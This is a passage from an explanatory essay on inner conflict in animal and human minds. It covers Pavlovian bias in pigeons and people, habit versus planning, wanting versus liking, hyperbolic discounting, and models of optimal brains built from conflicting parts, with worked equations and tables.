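These are trainers' reports, without control groups, and the Brelands picked them from a larger number of failures. But the Brelands had a strong commercial reason to make the tricks work, and new pigs kept developing the same problem. The failures were also far from universal. For example, only about 20% of the chickens they trained to knock plastic capsules off a slide began to drag the capsules into the cage and pound them on the floor.

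### How a learned preference and an innate impulse combine

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, built a mathematical model of the pigeon's conflict. On each trial, a simulated bird can withhold its peck and get a reward of 1, or peck and get 0. It learns three estimates, using the same kind of rule as the mouse in the maze:

- qN is the reward it expects if it withholds (N stands for "no go").
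- qG is the reward it expects if it pecks (G stands for "go").
- v is the reward it expects when the light comes on, averaged over whatever it tends to do.

The bird updates v on every trial, but it updates qN only after withholding and qG only after pecking.

Suppose first that the bird has no Pavlovian response. It favours each action according to how much better than average it expects that action to be, which is qN − v for withholding and qG − v for pecking. Only the difference between these two numbers affects its choice, so v cancels out:

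p(withhold) = σ(μ(qN − qG))

Here p(withhold) is the probability that the bird withholds its peck. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into one half, large positive numbers into nearly 1 and large negative numbers into nearly 0. The number μ controls how consistently the bird takes the action it favours.

The Pavlovian response enters through a weight, ω, between 0 and 1. The model multiplies both learned preferences by 1 − ω and then adds ωv to pecking alone, because pecking is what pigeons innately do when they expect food:

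- withhold: (1 − ω)(qN − v)
- peck: (1 − ω)(qG − v) + ωv

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the full equation:

p(withhold) = σ(μ((1 − ω)(qN − qG) − ωv))

The first term inside the outer brackets represents what the bird has learned about its actions. The second represents an impulse to peck that grows with the food the bird expects, regardless of what effect pecking has.

After long training, qN is 1 and qG is 0, so the bird has learned the consequences of both actions perfectly. Since it eats only when it withholds, v settles at the share of trials on which it withholds. If we call that share p, then:

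p = σ(μ(1 − ω − ωp))

Because p is on both sides, we look for a value that makes the two sides equal. With μ = 5 and ω = 0.8, the right-hand side is σ(1 − 4p). At p = 0.5 it is 0.27, which is below p, and at p = 0.3 it is 0.45, which is above p. The two sides are equal at about p = 0.38. The table gives the solutions for several weights, and for a more consistent bird with μ = 20.

| Weight on the Pavlovian impulse, ω | Share withheld, μ = 5 | Share withheld, μ = 20 |
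|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

When ω is 0.8, a bird that knows exactly how to get all the food still gets only 38% of it, so teaching it more would not help. Raising μ to make its choices more consistent would not help either, because μ amplifies the impulse along with the preference. At ω = 2/3, the impulse and the preference cancel exactly when the bird withholds half the time, so μ makes no difference.

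Acting on the impulse to peck also weakens it. If the bird in the 0.8 row kept expecting food on every trial, it would withhold only about 5% of the time. But pecking loses it food, so it expects food less and the impulse weakens. It then withholds more often and eats more, and the impulse recovers. This could explain why real pigeons often settle on a moderate amount of pecking instead of always pecking or stopping altogether.

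The same equation explains why Pavlovian responses are often useful. If pecking were the rewarded action, the impulse would push the bird towards the right choice before it had learned much about either option. Dayan and colleagues point out that pigeons take less time to start pecking reliably when food follows the light whether or not they peck than when they have to peck to get it.

Reproducing the pigeons' behaviour is only weak evidence for the model, because we can get almost any amount of pecking by choosing ω. The model also assumes that pigeons peck when they expect food and does not explain why. It is more useful for showing that an agent can work against its own interests without any part of it having a bad goal or a false belief.

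### The same goal with fewer actions

In Dayan and colleagues' model, the Pavlovian and instrumental parts value the same food, but the Pavlovian part can pursue it with only a few actions, mainly approach and withdrawal. They support this with the finding that animals will learn to press a lever just to turn on a light that used to come before food. Both parts seem to value the light, since the instrumental part works to turn it on and the Pavlovian part approaches it once it is on.

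The economists Loewenstein and O'Donoghue attribute such conflicts to a deliberative system with both long-term and short-term goals and an emotional system with only short-term goals. On their view, a dieter eats a cream bun because part of the dieter cares only about the next few minutes. Dayan and colleagues instead propose that the bun triggers an innate approach response, which looks short-sighted because the things we can approach are usually nearby.

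The animal experiments favour Dayan and colleagues' explanation. A part that cared only about eating soon should have stopped the pigeon from pecking, since the bird would then have eaten moments later. It should also have made the chicks move away from the cup, since that was the quickest way to reach it. Dayan and colleagues mention a similar case from the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, in which dogs had food on the far side of a curved fence. Those he released far from the food ran around the fence and ate it, while those he released close to the food ran straight at it and failed to reach it. Impatience doesn't explain these failures, because approaching got the animals no food at all.

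This does not settle what happens in the dieter, who does get the bun by approaching it. Dayan and colleagues accept that Pavlovian responses cannot explain all human impatience, since people also prefer earlier rewards in purely abstract choices, where there is nothing to approach.

The pigeon's Pavlovian part is best described as a fixed response that a learned prediction switches on. In the model, this part uses only v, a single number for how good the situation is. Experience can change how strongly this part promotes pecking, but not which action it promotes. It could also be described as missing the fact that pecking cancels the food, but no value of v could express a fact about a particular action.

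Dayan and colleagues also simulated how such a response might distort a longer plan. An agent crosses a grid of 8 by 12 squares to reach food inside a three-sided fence. The food's value falls by a tenth with each step needed to reach it, so food ten steps away is worth about 35% of its full value. Then a light that the agent associates with food comes on elsewhere. With a small ω, the agent still heads for the food. With a medium ω, its path depends on where it starts, and with a large ω, it goes to the light first from almost any starting point. The researchers compare this to someone on the way to work who is drawn into a bakery, or whose whole route bends towards it.

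The simulation generously assumes that the agent already knows the maze and that even its Pavlovian part takes the fence into account. The behavior of Köhler's dogs suggests that a real Pavlovian system might not do so.

Nearly all this evidence concerns food, although the conflict seemed most obvious with fear. Dayan and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that few experiments had set Pavlovian and instrumental responses to threats against each other. Such experiments are harder to design because a threat can make an animal withdraw, freeze or attack, so the experimenter cannot be sure which response to penalize. Dayan and colleagues cite one suggestive report, in which squirrel monkeys punished for biting a leash tended to bite it more.

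### Pavlovian bias in people

Experimenters can create the pigeon's problem for people with a go/no-go task, in which a person learns from wins and losses whether to respond to each picture or do nothing. For some pictures, people win by doing nothing. Lesaint and colleagues report that Guitart-Masip and colleagues found that many people have difficulty learning to hold back to get a reward. Learning to act to avoid a punishment also seems hard. Both difficulties make sense if expecting a reward encourages action and expecting a punishment discourages it.

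But these tasks leave it unclear whether expecting a reward makes people more active in general or makes them approach. In *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence in Instrumental and Pavlovian Responding*, Huys, Cools and colleagues (2011) separated the two by asking 46 people to sort pictures of mushrooms. In one block, people could move the cursor onto a mushroom to collect it, or do nothing and leave it. In the other, they could act to get rid of a mushroom, or do nothing and keep it. Some people got rid of mushrooms by moving the cursor away and clicking in an empty box, and others by releasing the mouse button. Correct choices usually won 20 cents and incorrect ones usually lost 20 cents. Acting was correct for half the mushrooms in each block, so people had equal reason to learn to approach and to withdraw.

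People then watched abstract patterns, each with its own sound, followed by a gain of €1 or 10 cents, no change, or a loss of 10 cents or €1. Finally, they sorted mushrooms again with these patterns in the background. The patterns carried no information about the mushrooms, and the experimenters told people to carry on with the task as before.

When the background had predicted gains, people were more likely to move towards a mushroom and less likely to get rid of one. When it had predicted losses, they did the reverse. Good backgrounds didn't just make people more active, because that would have increased both actions. The effect appeared in 45 of the 46 people for approach, but in only 30 for withdrawal. A model that added the background's influence to a learned preference, much like the pigeon equation, predicted every participant's choices better than chance, with an overall predictive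 probability of 0.75.

The result doesn't prove that an innate response moved people's hands, because a mistake about value could produce the same result. Someone who carelessly judged the mushroom and its background together would also collect more mushrooms on good backgrounds and throw away more on bad ones. Huys and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the movement from its meaning, "collect" or "throw away", and that the backgrounds may have influenced people's deliberate choices. The experimenters also didn't say explicitly whether the background patterns counted towards the final payment, which may have encouraged people to judge the two together.

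Another experiment that Huys and colleagues cite fits the idea of an impulse better. People will pay more for an appealing item when it is physically in front of them, but not when a sheet of plexiglass is in the way. They can still see the item, and it is just as valuable, but they can't reach out and take it. By contrast, the sheet of glass at the zoo did not stop Darwin from jumping.

Huys and colleagues also found a bias against active withdrawal before any patterns appeared. People learned about approaching and withdrawing equally well, but from the start they were less inclined to withdraw. This bias might be an innate default, perhaps because the task mostly offered rewards, or it might come from experience of how people usually use a computer mouse. Huys and colleagues regard Pavlovian responses as helpful starting assumptions, because learning every action from scratch takes time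 and can be dangerous. But these assumptions are sometimes wrong, and they persist even when the person has learned better.

### What sets the weight

In the model, how badly an agent behaves depends on ω, but the equation does not determine what ω should be. Dayan and colleagues expected it to be high by default, because evolution has tested approach and withdrawal over many generations. They suggested that some overarching control process could lower it when innate responses get in the way, and that this may be part of what we call willpower. They also suggested that the brain might infer ω from how reliable Pavlovian and instrumental choices have been in a given environment.

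Huys and colleagues mention a difficulty with the second suggestion. An instrumental part predicts what each action will bring, so the brain can check those predictions and see how uncertain they are. It is less clear how to calculate the certainty of a part that only triggers approach. The brain could perhaps compare how much food the animal gets when it follows the impulse and when it doesn't, but the instrumental part already learns this.

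Individuals may also differ in ω. Lesaint and colleagues used a related model, in which one part plans ahead and another is drawn to things that predict food. With a weight of 0.9 on the second part, simulated pigeons kept pecking, as most real pigeons did in the 1969 experiment. With a weight of 0.2, they soon stopped, like the pigeons of Sanabria and colleagues and the one successful bird from 1969. Rats provide some independent support for the idea, because when a lever signals food, some go to the lever and others go to where the food will arrive. However, Lesaint and colleagues set the weights by hand to match the birds' behaviour, and the two pigeon experiments used different procedures, which might explain the different results even if the birds' brains did not differ.

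A fixed weight ω for each animal would not by itself explain why the Brelands' pigs worked well for weeks before they began to root. Either ω rose, or it stayed the same and something else changed. Dayan and colleagues favour the second possibility. They suggest that innate responses interfere more with habits than with planning, and so become more disruptive as a well-practised task turns into a habit. They proposed to test this by disabling the brain regions that support either habits or planning, to see whether an animal that is still planning resists the drift.

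ω plausibly also depends on how much control the animal has over the outcome. Suppose food arrives on 60% of trials whatever the pigeon does. Then qN and qG are equal, so the learned preference drops out of the equation and leaves only the impulse. With μ = 5, a bird with ω = 0.8 would peck on about 92% of trials, and even a bird with ω = 0.2 would peck on about 65%. Neither would lose any food by pecking. It would therefore make sense for a brain to restrain innate responses only when its choices affect the outcome.

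This makes controllability hard to study, because people and animals should show more Pavlovian behaviour in uncontrollable situations even if the weight ω never changes. To show that the brain adjusts ω, an experimenter has to estimate it separately from the learned preferences, for example by fitting a model to the individual choices, and find that it differs between controllable and uncontrollable situations. An animal also has to try both actions to learn how much control it has, and a pigeon that pecks at every light will never find out that waiting would have fed it.

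In 2014, Lesaint and colleagues wrote that what might make the weight change from moment to moment was still unknown and debated. But they argued that both parts are active all the time, and that the brain does not simply switch between them. Their evidence was that rats' behavior falls along a range between going to the lever and going to the food, and that even rats that go to the food treat the place where it arrives a little like food.

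## Habits, cravings and impatience

The pigeons' pecking never earned them any food, but many actions that people regret once brought them something worth having. A smoker who has decided to quit might light a cigarette out of habit, because of a craving, or because pleasure now seems worth more than better health in thirty years. The action looks the same each time, but the brain may be pursuing different things or working from different information.

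### Stored values and fresh calculations

Someone who drives to their old office a week after changing jobs is probably under habitual control. They are acting on stored values or responses, without considering where the drive now leads. Under goal-directed control, they would predict the outcome of each route and judge how much they currently want it.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, explain what each method requires. Suppose a rat presses a lever to drop a pellet into a tray, then pushes a flap to reach it. To calculate what pressing is worth, the rat has to know which situation each action leads to, what it will find there and how much it wants that now. A rat that is full can then work out that pressing the lever and pushing the flap would let it eat, but that eating is worth little to it. If its appetite changes, the value it calculates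 for pressing changes too.

The problem with this method is that the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. With two actions available at each step, there are four sequences of two actions but 1,024 of ten. An animal can save time by considering only some of them, but it may then miss the best one. Or it can store a value for each action, like the mouse in the maze, and skip the calculation. A stored value is quick to use, but the rat may have to press the lever and get an unwanted pellet several times before the value falls.

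The devaluation test, in which experimenters make a food less desirable, can reveal which method a rat is using. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic result, which the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and colleagues first reported. After moderate training, rats press a lever less for pellets they no longer want, but after extensive training they keep pressing.

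A single system that became less flexible with practice could also produce this result. Studies of brain damage give better evidence for two parts. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews experiments on the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Rats with damage to its outer upper part still take account of an outcome's value after extensive training, while rats with damage to its inner upper part form habits early. Each part can apparently control the rat without much help from the other.

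### The more certain part takes control

If both methods are available, the brain needs some way to choose between them when their estimates differ. Both estimate the value of an action, so Daw and colleagues propose that the brain acts on the more certain estimate, meaning the one with the lower expected squared error.

Early in training, planning should be more accurate because it makes better use of each experience. A rat that finds food behind the flap can immediately work out that every sequence of actions ending there is worth more. Stored values improve more slowly, because the brain updates each one partly from other stored values that may still be wrong, but they become accurate with enough practice. Planning keeps some errors however much the rat practises, because the rat has to take shortcuts when it plans, and these errors add up over a long sequence.

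This can go wrong, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose a well-trained rat has a stored value of 3.5 for pressing, with an expected squared error of 0.5. Its planned estimate is about the same but has an expected squared error of 1, so the stored value controls the rat. We then feed the rat until pellets are worth nothing to it. The planned estimate drops to 0. The stored value is still 3.5, and the brain still rates its squared error at 0.5, though the true figure is now 3.5², or about 12. The rat keeps pressing because its brain has updated neither the stored value nor the estimate of that value's error.

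The proposal also explains why some actions become habits more easily than others. Actions close to the reward tend to stay goal-directed, and so do actions in tasks with several responses and outcomes. In some experiments, rats perform the first action in a sequence for food but leave out the second, as if they only then realised they didn't want the food. This makes sense if planning is more reliable one step from the food than two.

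Some full rats keep pressing a lever for food pellets unless they have previously tasted the pellets while full. The usual explanation is that they have to learn that pellets are less enjoyable on a full stomach. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that the planning system's estimate of the pellets' value falls at once but becomes less certain, because the system has no experience of pellets in this state. The habit system's stored value then controls behavior until tasting the pellets restores the estimate's certainty. If this is right, disabling the habit system should make full rats stop pressing even without the taste. The usual explanation predicts no such effect.

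Certainty might not decide between habit and planning, though. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that planning may take time and energy, and that an animal might rely on habits because they require less of both, even when it knows they are less accurate. They also allow that the brain might blend the two estimates in proportion to their certainty instead of choosing one. Most of the experiments they discuss are too simple to show whether rats search through sequences of future actions.

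Daw, Niv and Dayan's *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and striatal systems for behavioural control* contrasts its theory with the popular idea that self-control is a struggle between reason and emotion. Both controllers in the theory are rational, in the sense that they try to get as much reward as possible. On this account, a habit has the same goal as the rest of the agent but relies on old information. An older theory treats a habit as a fixed, learned response to a cue, with no stored value. Devaluation alone cannot decide between these theories, because both predict that the rat will keep pressing. But neither theory gives the habit a goal of its own, so neither implies that the driver who ends up at the old office has a part that wants to work there.

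### Why habits are hard to produce in the laboratory

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show that people develop habits in the same way as rats. Volunteers pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of practice then pressed less for that snack, while people with three days kept pressing. The two groups had only 16 and 15 people.

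De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that more practice makes people less flexible, including two attempts with Tricomi's task, and failed every time. In one of the other experiments, students pressed a left or right pedal to avoid a shock to the left or right wrist. Some had two practice trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the shock machine from one wrist and told the students they had done so. Those with more practice were no more likely than the others to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. This is not very surprising, since 33 trials is little practice compared with years of reaching for a light switch.

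Two more teams (Pool et al. and Gera et al.) repeated the snack experiment and also found that extra practice had no effect. However, most of their participants kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten, even after a single day of practice. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further practice adds nothing.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspect that these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they earned and could save it for later. The paper mentions a similar problem with smokers, who keep working for cigarettes after smoking their fill because they know they will want more. In such cases, it makes sense to keep pressing for a "devalued" reward.

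To avoid this problem, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money. After one or three days of practice, 107 students learned that one of two outcomes would now cost them money instead of earning it. Both groups pressed much less for that outcome. The researchers classed about 77% of the students with three days of practice as having adjusted a lot, compared with 56% of those with one day. If practice had been creating habits, fewer of the three-day students should have adjusted a lot.

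Students who still rated the two outcomes as similarly attractive tended to adjust less, with a correlation of 0.32. The researchers found similar but weaker correlations when they reanalysed the data from Pool and Gera. So some of the apparent habits were probably attempts to get something people still wanted. But correlations of this size leave most of the differences between people unexplained, and the money experiment gave only weak evidence that practice had no effect.

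The other standard test has not worked better. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) examined a version in which responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it, and it did not reveal the expected habits.

Habits seem to show more when people have little time to respond. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned the correct response to each of four pictures, either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the pictures. People with more practice mistakenly gave the old response more often, but only when they had to answer quickly. Practice may therefore produce habits that people usually override before anyone sees them. A person who never gives the old response when given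 enough time could still have a part that is ready to give it.

Researchers may also need to study habits for longer. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that repetition made people describe their responses as more automatic, but did not make them respond more habitually. The paper suggests that measurable habits may take weeks or months to form, and notes that extensive training doesn't always produce habits in animals.

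These difficulties affect how we should interpret people who keep doing things they no longer have reason to do. In some devaluation tests, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding more than others do. Unusually strong habits could explain this, but so could weak planning. De Wit and colleagues think that their own failure to produce habits through practice fits the weak-planning explanation. If they are right, a person can lose an inner conflict because the part that pursues the goal they endorse is weak, even if the opposing part is no stronger than anyone else's.

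### Wanting and liking

People can act out of habit without feeling drawn to anything, whereas someone with a craving does feel drawn, sometimes to a thing they no longer enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge explains this by separating "liking", the pleasure of receiving a reward, from "wanting", the pull that the reward or something associated with it has on a person or animal.

In *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson (2016) attribute wanting and liking to different brain systems. Wanting comes from large, robust systems that include the chemical messenger dopamine, while liking comes from smaller, more fragile systems and does not depend on dopamine. In their theory of addiction, drugs can make the wanting system more sensitive, so that the sight of a lighter or a certain street corner produces an intense urge even if the drug has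 become no more pleasant. This kind of wanting also differs from a considered desire, since a smoker can feel a powerful urge to smoke and sincerely want not to.

The body's needs affect wanting too. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits the psychologist Frederick Toates with the idea that a cue's attraction depends on what an animal has learned about it and on the animal's current state. The smell of bread attracts a hungry person more than a full one, perhaps because the hungry person remembers enjoying bread when hungry before. To find out whether a bodily state can change a cue's attraction without such memories, experimenters need to test an animal in a state it has never been in.

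### Rats that approach a cue for disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found such a state in salt deficiency, which laboratory rats normally never experience. (This is a different Robinson.) They trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the walls, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube always squirted water about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. After another, the rat received a sugar solution, and after a third, it received nothing. Nothing the rats did could affect what they received.

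The rats liked the sugar and soon approached and nibbled its lever. They gaped in disgust at the salt, and learned to turn away from its lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings of the levers with their tastes, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that mimic the effects of severe salt loss. The next day, the rats saw the levers again but got no salt or sugar.

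The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it within seconds, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pushed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. They had never tasted this solution when short of salt, so they could not have learned that it would now taste good. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever barely changed and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the injections had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers in general. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the rats partly returned to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the very salty solution again.

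*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier studies with similar results, in which salt-deprived rats chose to drink a sour or bitter liquid that had once been mixed with salt, even when it no longer contained any. Robinson and Berridge's result is more striking because their rats had learned to avoid the lever, and because a metal lever cannot satisfy a rat's need for salt.

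A stored value cannot explain this behaviour. The learning rule for the mouse in the maze would have made the lever's value more negative with every squirt of salt, and only new experience could have raised it. The rats must have stored something about what the lever predicted, such as a salty taste, and then evaluated that taste according to what their bodies needed at the time.

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with an equation from the earlier model. In simplified form, it is:

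wanting = r + log κ + γV

Here r is the value the animal has learned for the cue, κ (kappa) represents the current state of the brain's wanting systems, and γV is the discounted value of whatever comes next. In the state the rat was in when it learned about the lever, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. Suppose r is −2 and γV is 0. If salt loss raises log κ to 5, wanting rises to +3 without any new learning.

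This equation shows how wanting could change so suddenly, but not why only the salt lever became attractive. If κ increased equally for every cue, the lever that predicted nothing should have become attractive too. Some process outside the equation has to match the rat's lack of salt to the lever that predicts salt. Robinson and Berridge accept that the rats needed to remember the salty taste as well as its value.

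The pigeon model in the previous section gave the Pavlovian part only one number, for how good the situation is. That is too simple for these rats, whose Pavlovian part seems to have predicted which taste was coming and updated that taste's value at once. The actions it prompted were much less flexible, since nibbling a lever brings no salt. So a part can have current information about how much an outcome matters and still prompt actions that do nothing to obtain it.

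It may even have had better information than the part that plans actions. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which salt-deprived rats did not work harder for salt until they had tasted it while deprived. But the evidence is mixed. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that learned to press a lever, some for water and others for a salt solution. When the rats later became short of salt, those that had worked for the solution pressed more, even though the lever no longer delivered anything to either group.

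This experiment does not show that the rats wanted something without liking it. Towards the end of the salt lever's appearance, more than 80% of them licked their lips or paws, as rats do when they taste something pleasant. When the experimenters later gave them the salty solution, most of their reactions were positive. The rats wanted the salt although they remembered only a disgusting taste, but their wanting still matched how pleasant it would taste now. The researchers also did not block dopamine to see whether the rats would still approach the lever. In separate rats, they found more neural activity in areas linked to dopamine when the cue and the salt shortage came together, which fits Berridge's theory but does not show that dopamine caused the approach.

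Robinson and Berridge argue that if the brain can make a cue for something disgusting attractive, it could make cues for drugs, which have given pleasure, far more attractive. That is a reasonable possibility, but an animal short of salt needs it, and evolution has had a long time to adapt rats to finding it. Drug cravings did not evolve to meet a need like this, so we need evidence from addiction itself to show that the same process is involved.

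A more extreme experiment made rats want something that was of no use to them. In *Wanting what hurts*, researchers used a laser to stimulate neurons in rats' central amygdala when the rats encountered a rod that gave them electric shocks. The rats began to seek out the rod, and repeatedly climbed over a protective barrier to reach it. They also sought out sounds and smells associated with the shocks. The paper suggests that the rats were attracted to the rod itself, and may have found the shocks as unpleasant as ever.

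Craving is the strongest candidate so far for a part with a different goal. A rat that climbs a barrier to reach a rod is doing more than repeating one fixed movement, and a smoker's craving persists even when they know what smoking does to their lungs. But the goal could be either the cigarettes or a cue such as the packet. A craving for cigarettes should weaken once the smoker has had enough nicotine. If the craving is for the cue, the smoker may be drawn to the packet even if no part of them values what smoking does for them.

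### Why people change their minds about waiting

Impatience can cause conflict even when someone wants only one kind of thing. Suppose a person prefers 100 pounds in 13 days to 50 pounds in ten. Ten days later, they take the 50 pounds immediately instead of waiting three more days for the 100. The only change is that both payments are ten days closer.

A common formula for this is hyperbolic discounting:

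V = A/(1 + kD)

In the formula V = A/(1 + kD), V is the value of a reward to the person now, A is its amount, D is the delay and k measures how impatient the person is. If k is 1 per day, 50 pounds now is worth 50/(1 + 0), or 50, and 100 pounds in three days is worth 100/(1 + 3), or 25, so the person takes the 50. Ten days earlier, the 50 is worth 50/(1 + 10), or about 4.5, and the 100 is worth 100/(1 + 13), or about 7.1, so the person prefers to wait for the 100. Most people are much less impatient about money than a k of 1 implies, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

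| Days until the 50 | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100, three days later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 100 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 | 100 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | Neither |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 50 |

The preference reverses two days before the smaller payment. The two values are equal when 50/(1 + D) = 100/(4 + D), where D is the number of days until the smaller payment, which gives D = 2. A less impatient person may never reverse their preference. If k is 0.25 per day, the 100 is worth about 57 even when the 50 is available immediately, so the person always waits.

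The preference reverses because a three-day wait cuts the reward's value by 75% if the wait starts today, but by only about 21% if it starts in ten days. Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay, as the food did with each step in the maze simulation in the previous section. If it loses a tenth each day, 100 pounds after a three-day wait is always worth the same as about 73 pounds at the start of the wait. That is more than 50, whether the wait starts today or in ten days. An exponential discounter can be very impatient but will not change their mind merely because time has passed.

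Doubt about whether the later payment will arrive can explain why someone wants their money early, but it is a poor explanation for why they abandon a plan to wait when nothing has gone wrong. A fixed daily risk of losing the payment would lower its value by the same proportion for each day of delay, which is exponential discounting and produces no reversal. If the person is unsure how large the risk is, their preferences can look hyperbolic in advance, but ten days without a mishap should reassure them and make them more willing to wait.

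### Whether impatience needs two systems

The formula produces the reversal with a single rule for valuing rewards, so the reversal can be explained without a struggle between a patient part and an impatient one. On this explanation, what a person prefers at one time conflicts with what they prefer at another, and the parts of their mind need not disagree at any one moment.

Two parts could also produce a reversal. Suppose one part counts every payment in full, however late, and the other counts only payments available today. If the patient part has 40% of the influence and the impatient part has 60%, then 50 pounds today is worth 50 and 100 pounds in three days is worth 40, so the person takes the 50. If the person chooses ten days before the earlier payment, the impatient part counts neither, so the 50 is worth 20 and the 100 is worth 40, and the person chooses the 100. Dayan and colleagues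 note that Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's theory, which has a deliberative and an emotional system, can also produce hyperbolic discounting if people ignore how much willpower they will need later.

These versions predict different choices when the smaller payment is one day away. In the table, the person already prefers the 50, but the patient and impatient parts in the example would still choose the 100. More complicated pairs of systems could match the formula more closely, so choices alone are unlikely to show which version is right.

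McClure, Laibson, Loewenstein and Cohen looked for the two systems in the brain, and reported in 2004 that separate neural systems value immediate and delayed rewards. When people chose between payments, several areas associated with reward were more active if one payment was available immediately. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delays. This is what we would expect if one system valued only immediate rewards and another valued delayed rewards as well.

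However, people usually value an immediate payment more than a delayed one. A brain area that tracks value in general would therefore be more active when a payment is immediate, even if it doesn't respond to immediacy itself. In 2007, Kable and Glimcher tested this by estimating from people's choices how quickly each person discounted delayed payments. If the reward areas responded only to immediate payments, their activity should have fallen steeply with delay in everyone, patient or not. Kable and Glimcher reported instead that the activity followed how much each person valued the payments, and argued that the brain has one value signal for immediate and delayed rewards.

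Kable and Glimcher's explanation can account for both results, but the second is hard to explain if the reward areas value only immediate rewards. So it now looks unlikely that these areas form a separate, purely impatient system. Different parts of the brain might still contribute to a single value signal, or one part might restrain an action after another has valued it. Finding one signal near the end of the process does not show how many parts helped to produce it.

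Dayan and colleagues offer another reason to doubt that a part of the mind has only short-term goals. As explained earlier, they think some apparent impatience is really a Pavlovian approach response to something within reach. They also point out that animal experiments on planning and habit fit well with two controllers that share the same goals and differ only in the information they use. If that is true of people, a conflict over a cream bun need not arise between parts that value the future differently.

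In the plexiglass experiment in the previous section, people offered less for items they couldn't reach. An approach response explains this more easily than discounting does, because the discounting formula has no term for whether a person can reach an item. But discounting still better explains why someone spends money they had meant to pay into a pension, since they aren't reaching for anything in front of them.

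## Why a mind built for one purpose can contain conflicting parts

A smoker who buys cigarettes in the evening and throws them away the next morning has wasted most of the money. Inner conflict often wastes effort too. An animal that weighed everything once and then acted on the result would seem to do better, so we might expect natural selection to have removed such conflicts.

Evolution may have failed to produce a mind without conflicting parts. It has to work with the brains that already exist, and people crave many things that did not exist when human brains evolved. But some theoretical work suggests that even the best brain an animal could have might contain conflicting parts.

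### How a brain's limits can make conflict worthwhile

In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) used a mathematical analysis of decision-making structures. They found that, under natural physiological limits, an optimal decision-making system with a single purpose can include "selfish" agents that conflict with each other.

This result depends on the brain's limits. Without them, a brain could send every fact to every part and work out the best action at once, leaving little for its parts to conflict over. Real brains have a limited number of neurons, which take time to signal and need energy to run.

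The following example, which is mine rather than Livnat and Pippenger's and uses invented numbers, shows how such limits can make a conflict useful. A bird feeding on a lawn sees 100 shadows in a season, of which five are hawks. Each time it flees, it loses feeding time, which does it 1 unit of harm. A hawk that catches it does 100 units. The bird needs three seconds to recognise a hawk, but a hawk reaches it in one. If the bird always waits until it recognises the shadow, the five hawks do it 500 units of harm. If it flees from every shadow, it suffers only 100. So it does better with a fast part that flees from every shadow, even though a slower part will then find 95 times that there was no hawk.

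Now suppose the bird knows that 20 of the harmless shadows come from a branch swaying over the lawn. If the fast part had this information, the bird would save 20 units. But if the neurons to carry the information take 30 units to grow and run, the bird is better off without them. So it will keep fleeing from a shadow it knows is harmless, much as Darwin jumped back from a snake behind glass.

The parts of this bird share a goal but have different information. A selfish part would also have a different goal, pursuing only some of what the animal needs. Such a part could still be useful because it can be simple. A part that considers only food needs no information about hawks, as long as another part considers hawks and something weighs the two against each other. Courts work similarly, with two lawyers arguing opposite sides and a judge deciding.

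Conflict can sometimes make a group's conclusions more accurate. *Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures* models how the members of a social group work out who is dominant. It extends a model of how neurons accumulate evidence to cover several individuals with their own interests, then compares the resulting power structure with their true fighting abilities. It reports that conflicts of interest can improve accuracy, which benefits everyone in the group. Parts of a brain don't fight for rank, so this is only an analogy, but it shows that removing a conflict can also remove something useful.

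Limited resources can also divide a task among a mind's parts without creating conflict. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) finds that decision-making units with limited resources are best arranged so that each specialises in its own region of the problem. Two specialists could still conflict when a situation seems to fall in both their regions. For example, a snake behind glass seems to belong to the part that deals with snakes, but it actually belongs to the part that deals with glass.

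Habit and planning may be a real example of parts that share a purpose, as Drummond and Niv (2024) argue. If planning were instant and effortless, stored values would be much less useful, and the brain would have less need to judge whether the estimate from habit or the one from planning is more certain.

Livnat and Pippenger's result shows that an optimal design can include conflict, but not that ours does. To apply it to a craving for cigarettes, someone would have to show that the brain faces the relevant limits and that a brain without the craving, or without whatever produces it, would do worse overall. The second condition is doubtful. More plausibly, a system for wanting useful things was worth having, and cigarettes trigger it.

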